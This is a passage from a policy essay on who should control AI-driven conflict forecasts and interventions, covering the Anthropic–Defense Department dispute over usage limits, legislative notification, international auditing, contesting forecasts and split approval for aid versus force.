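| Funder or aid coordinator | Knows what agencies can deliver | Minutes to days | Fears both waste and late aid | Comes from donors, not recipients | Agrees triggers and releases money |
| International body | Depends on what states share | Days to months | Members protect themselves and their allies | Broad but unequal | The UN Security Council can authorise force |
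| Affected communities | Know local signs of violence | Hours to days | Want protection; may favour one side | Strong moral claim, little formal power | Local reports count in some aid triggers |
| Software supplier | Knows the model's faults, but may not see its use | Slow once the model is deployed | Profit and reputation | None from the public | Contract terms, training and new versions |
| Independent auditor | Good if the law gives access | Weeks to months | Depends on who pays | Borrowed from whoever appoints it | Usually reports without being able to stop anything |

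The analyst is well placed to pause a forecast but not to make the final decision. In the invented June deployment, she saw that the whole rise came from one district and sent the brief on anyway. A ministry could let her hold any forecast for 24 hours while she checks its data, and let only the minister lift the hold, in writing. The minister would still decide, but would know that somebody doubted the number. If an attack might come within hours, the minister should be able to lift the hold at once.

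Voters or parliament can remove a minister, so she has a better claim to the final decision than anyone who works for her. A commander has authority only because the government delegated it. He should be able to stop an operation that has gone wrong, but not start an intervention.

For cheap aid, the coordinator is the natural choice because she can act within minutes and knows whether the supplies exist. But communities have a better claim to the override on actions that put them in danger. If an agency's trucks would reveal to an armed group where people are sheltering, those people should be able to turn the trucks away. Each community's veto should cover only what happens in its own area, so that it can't stop help for a rival group. In Akobo, for example, the Lou Nuer could use a veto over work with the Murle to hurt them in their feud. Agencies should also consult people besides the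 local leaders.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

A dispute involving Claude began in late 2025 and tested how much power a supplier has over a government. Claude's military uses included intelligence analysis and operational planning. The dispute wasn't about conflict forecasts, but a government could apply the same contract terms to a forecasting system.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The military's terms allowed uses that the commercial terms did not, including offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

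That autumn the department asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He met Anthropic's leaders on 24 February and called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and their concerns "understandable". He also told them that the department had other suppliers, and that those suppliers would never hold a veto over it.

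Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, a legal category meant for sources that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the limits. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused on 26 February. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he called the threats contradictory because one treated Claude as a danger and the other treated it as essential.

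On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving some six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal letter that arrived on 4 March was narrower. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) read it as covering only the use of Claude as a direct part of the department's contracts. On the morning of 4 March, Emil Michael, the department's negotiator, had written "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about new contract language.

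Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the department had relied on two different laws. A California judge temporarily blocked the wider ban, but on 8 April the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the exclusion from military work. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the appeals judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in wartime procurement. MeriTalk, a government-technology news outlet, explained that Anthropic could keep working for other agencies while the cases continued, but not on Defense Department contracts.

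On 27 August the California court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and argued only that it could not trust the company. The court also confirmed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

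*DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 11 September that the Department of Defense had nearly finished replacing Anthropic for classified work.

Two weeks later the D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled for the department by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The California ruling did not settle this case because it was made under a different law, while this case concerned a 2018 law on supply-chain security. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Hegseth had stayed within his authority. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the May hearing she had called the department's decision a "spectacular overreach", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called the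 ruling a victory for Trump and the Pentagon.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) argues that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling when Congress's own words pointed to different threats. Vincent reported on 21 October that a bipartisan group of 17 former officials had also urged the court to reconsider, warning that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case.

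### How far a supplier's limits should go

Amodei's argument about weapons was mostly that current models, including Claude, were too unreliable to run fully autonomous ones, though he thought such weapons might one day be vital to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with AI. The US government can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation.

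A supplier often knows more than its customer about how a model fails. If a forecasting company learned that its model misclassified military parades as coups, the company would be reckless to let a ministry use the model to trigger strikes automatically. But the surveillance limit is a judgment about what the law should be, and Anthropic has no more authority on that question than anyone else.

The government objects that nobody elected the company. Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026) that a military can't plan reliably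 if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses. A company's policy, owners or chief executive can also change.

This objection would rule out a live veto. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a limit. A commander can't wait for a company to answer the phone during an attack. But the California court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy, which the court described as purely contractual. The department had physical control of the model, and Anthropic couldn't see the military's prompts or technically enforce the limits, so it had to rely on the department's promise to follow them.

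A supplier should be able to set general limits before it signs a contract, publish them, and warn its customer about faults it discovers later. It should not be able to approve or block individual operations. A government that dislikes the limits can buy from someone else, as the department did. Punishing a supplier beyond the loss of the contract is a mistake, because the next company to find a fault may keep quiet about it.

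The power to refuse also depends on competition. If one of five suppliers refuses to connect its forecasts to weapons, the government can use the other four. But a refusal by all five would in effect set national policy, which is a much more serious problem for democracy. Küsters and Conradie expect similar disputes elsewhere because they attribute this one to how governments deploy AI, not to one company's views. They also argue that unilateral Western limits make strategic sense only if other states make commitments that outsiders can verify.

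Outside nuclear weapons, few laws address whether software may start an intervention, so a clause allowing "any lawful use" is a weak limit. A ministry could accept it in good faith and still automate far too much. A legislature has a much better claim than a company to set the missing rules.

### What a legislature can learn in time

Legislators can't regulate a system they don't know about. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that no domestic legislature has reviewed a decision to authorise an autonomous cyber weapon before the weapon acted. They propose that governments notify a legislative committee with access to classified information within 72 hours of authorising one. The notice would name the intended targets and the foreseeable damage to others, and confirm who authorised the weapon and that somebody had reviewed whether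 the expected harm was proportionate. Because a written notice is easy to fake, the committee could question the reviewers in a closed session. It would later publish a redacted summary.

Malik and colleagues compared oversight bodies in six democracies and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often keep them away from current operations, apparently because governments agreed to share secrets only if nobody questioned operations while they were under way.

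- **Australia:** The intelligence committee can't review particular operations, whether past, present or proposed.
- **Britain:** The committee can examine an operation only if it and the prime minister both agree that the operation isn't part of anything ongoing. The head of the government can therefore block scrutiny of the government.
- **France:** The committee can't see current operations or the instructions that authorised them.
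- **Germany:** The committee oversees the intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units.
- **India:** The defence committee has no legal right to secret operational briefings.
- **United States:** The intelligence committees can receive notice of covert action, but cyber operations under military command follow different rules. The government must report some operations, mainly attempts to kill or capture a particular person, within 48 hours, while its military cyber operations need only a briefing every three months.

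Canada's model is better. A minister can block the review committee from examining a current operation if the review would be harmful, but must give reasons and lift the block when the operation ends. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to notify the committee when an operation starts. They compiled the comparison themselves. Three runs of a language model produced the same count of qualifying bodies, but that is weaker evidence than a review by independent lawyers.

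The best time to notify a legislative committee is when a ministry connects a forecast to an automatic action. If the ministry does this in January and the forecast triggers the action in September, legislators have eight months to object. If they were notified only after the action, even within 72 hours, they could no longer prevent it. The ministry should also report any change to the threshold that triggers the action, since lowering it from 80% to 30% could matter more than the original decision.

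The proposal exempts purely defensive systems, which is a serious gap. Ashley Deeks's example of a cyber-defence system that damages an attacker's networks would probably be exempt, because a government would call it defence even though it could start a war. The duty to notify should depend on whether the system can cause harm abroad. Notification alone also gives legislators no power to stop anything. They would still need to cut funding, change the law or put pressure on the minister, all of which are difficult when the minister's party has a majority.

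### Auditors and the United Nations

National committees can't judge another country's system, and dangerous forecasts often concern foreign territory. In an article for the United Nations University, Marwala proposes independent international auditors with "real authority" to assess high-risk AI systems. He also proposes shared data spaces with access rules, partly to keep a few powerful states from controlling forecasts about everyone else. He wants common transparency standards that don't require states to disclose sensitive capabilities.

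Independent auditing can conflict with military secrecy. An auditor could test a public model against past wars without seeing any secrets, but might have no way to check a military model that relies mainly on intercepted messages. As a compromise, the auditor could write test cases with planted errors, and the ministry could run them on its own secure machines while an inspector watches. The inspector would learn how often the system failed without learning where its data came from. This would not show how the ministry uses the system when no inspector is present.

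Marwala does not explain what should happen after a bad audit. Auditors work too slowly to veto a particular action, but a bad result could reduce the system's authority. For example, a model that released money unless somebody stopped it could go back to needing a manager's approval until it passed a new test. A national law or a funder's contract could require this for aid, but a powerful state is unlikely to accept the same rule for its use of force.

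The UN's current work is more modest. UNIDIR, its disarmament research institute, planned to open a forum on military AI on 22 October 2026, according to UN News' *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare* (2026). The forum is to draft voluntary guidelines for companies, agree on definitions of words such as "autonomy", and address misuse by armed groups. Shared definitions are useful because two governments can both promise "human control" and mean different things. But the forum has no power to inspect a system or stop an intervention, and voluntary guidelines won't do much to restrain a customer that insists on "any lawful use".

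The UN Secretary-General also wants a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons. Such a treaty might not cover software whose forecasts lead a cabinet to start a war fought without those weapons.

In September 2026 the United States proposed that it and China warn each other about AI incidents that could threaten national security. Such warnings could help when two countries' models react to each other. If a software fault put one side's forces on alert, that side could say so before the other responded. But the other side would have to believe the explanation, which is hard in a crisis, so the two governments would need to practise with smaller incidents first.

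### When a country disputes its own forecast

Marwala wants forecasts to be "contestable", but he mainly means by the officials who use them. The country a forecast describes has at least as much reason to contest it, and its government may know that the score rose because of a parade or because some attacks were counted twice.

A government planning violence would object to the forecast, as would one that was not. Suppose a model gives a 40% chance that a government will attack a minority region. If 95% of governments planning an attack would deny it, and 99% of those not planning one would, a denial lowers the risk only to about 39%. Now suppose outsiders ask to send observers, and 10% of governments planning an attack would let them in, compared with 60% of the others. Accepting the observers would lower the risk from 40% to about 10%, and refusing them would raise it to 60%. These figures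 are invented, but they show why a right to contest forecasts should give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake.

Governments should therefore have the right to reply to a forecast and ask for corrections, but not to suspend it. The developers could publish the reply beside the estimate, and an independent checker could rule on factual errors within, say, ten days. Until then, the forecast would stay up and aid would continue. The checker should see the underlying reports, but the government shouldn't, because an army preparing an attack could use them to find the people who reported the preparations.

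The right to correct a forecast should also extend to people who think it is too low. Before the Rohingya exodus of 2017, Myanmar's government had no reason to correct the UN refugee agency's rating of Bangladesh as a medium risk, but Rohingya leaders did. If only governments had this right, they would push forecasts down where the state itself is the main danger.

A stronger right makes sense when another country is considering force. A government that fears an attack in three months has time to ask its neighbour for an explanation, and it gives up little by asking, since a forecast alone would not justify a strike. If it has specific evidence of an attack within hours, asking could let the attacker strike first, but the government would then be relying more on that evidence than on the forecast.

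A government that is the likely aggressor may already hold an override on aid, because agencies usually need its consent to work in its territory. It can refuse visas or close a road without disputing the forecast. Agencies can reduce this power by storing supplies across the border and sending money directly to families, but they can't remove it.

### One body to start, another to stop

Split control means one body must approve an action before it starts and a different body can stop it. Germany has a similar arrangement for armed deployments abroad. Parliament must normally approve a deployment before it begins and can later withdraw its approval. In an emergency, the government may deploy troops first and seek approval afterwards.

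Requiring several approvals blocks more bad proposals, but also more good ones. Suppose software produces 100 proposals, of which 20 are justified. Each approving body accepts 90% of the justified proposals and 30% of the others, and the bodies judge independently. As in the earlier examples, each action costs 1 unit, a justified action averts a loss of 20 units, and unjustified force does a further 50 units of harm.

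| Approvals needed | Justified proposals approved | Unjustified proposals approved | Net benefit if the action is aid | Net benefit if the action is force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 24 | 318 | −882 |
| 2 | 16.2 | 7.2 | 301 | −59 |
| 3 | 14.6 | 2.2 | 275 | 167 |

Requiring extra approvals makes aid slightly less useful but turns force from a large loss into a gain. This is a good reason to let one coordinator or a preset rule start cheap aid, but require several bodies to approve before a government uses force.

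Dividing authority among several bodies helps only if they are independent. If the minister, the cabinet and a parliamentary committee all read the same one-page brief and agree every time, three approvals are no better than one. They may be worse if each body assumes that the others have checked the data. At least one body should therefore have its own analysts and its own access to the evidence. The power to stop an action is also of little use if the body that started it controls access to the evidence, as Britain's prime minister can.

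Split control is most likely to cause paralysis during a massacre. If three bodies meet one after another and each takes five days, the decision takes 15 days. The genocide in Rwanda lasted about 100 days, and many of the victims died in the first few weeks. The UN Security Council can also deadlock, because any of its five permanent members can veto a decision to authorise force, even if that member is allied with the likely aggressor.

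An emergency rule could reduce delay inside a single government. It might let a minister send a small force to protect civilians for 72 hours, with the host country's consent or other legal authority, and the mission would end unless the legislature extended it. The minister should need a report from the ground that killing has begun or is about to begin. If a forecast were enough, every alarm would count as an emergency. The rule can't supply legal authority when the Security Council is deadlocked.

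Stopping an intervention can also be dangerous. If peacekeepers have gathered 5,000 people around a base and a committee orders an immediate withdrawal, those people may be worse off than if nobody had come. An order to stop should therefore halt new operations at once but allow time to move civilians or hand over their protection. An air strike can be cancelled immediately because that leaves nobody waiting for help.

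Once a rocket is in flight, there is no time for several bodies to share control, so they have to approve the defensive system and its limits in advance. The same arrangement could govern changes to forecasting software. The minister and a legislative committee would both have to agree to give a system more authority over force or lower its threshold for force, but either could reduce its authority alone. If the model has started to miss real attacks, waiting for both approvals could delay the repair by weeks, and officials would need to be able to raise an alarm themselves in the meantime.
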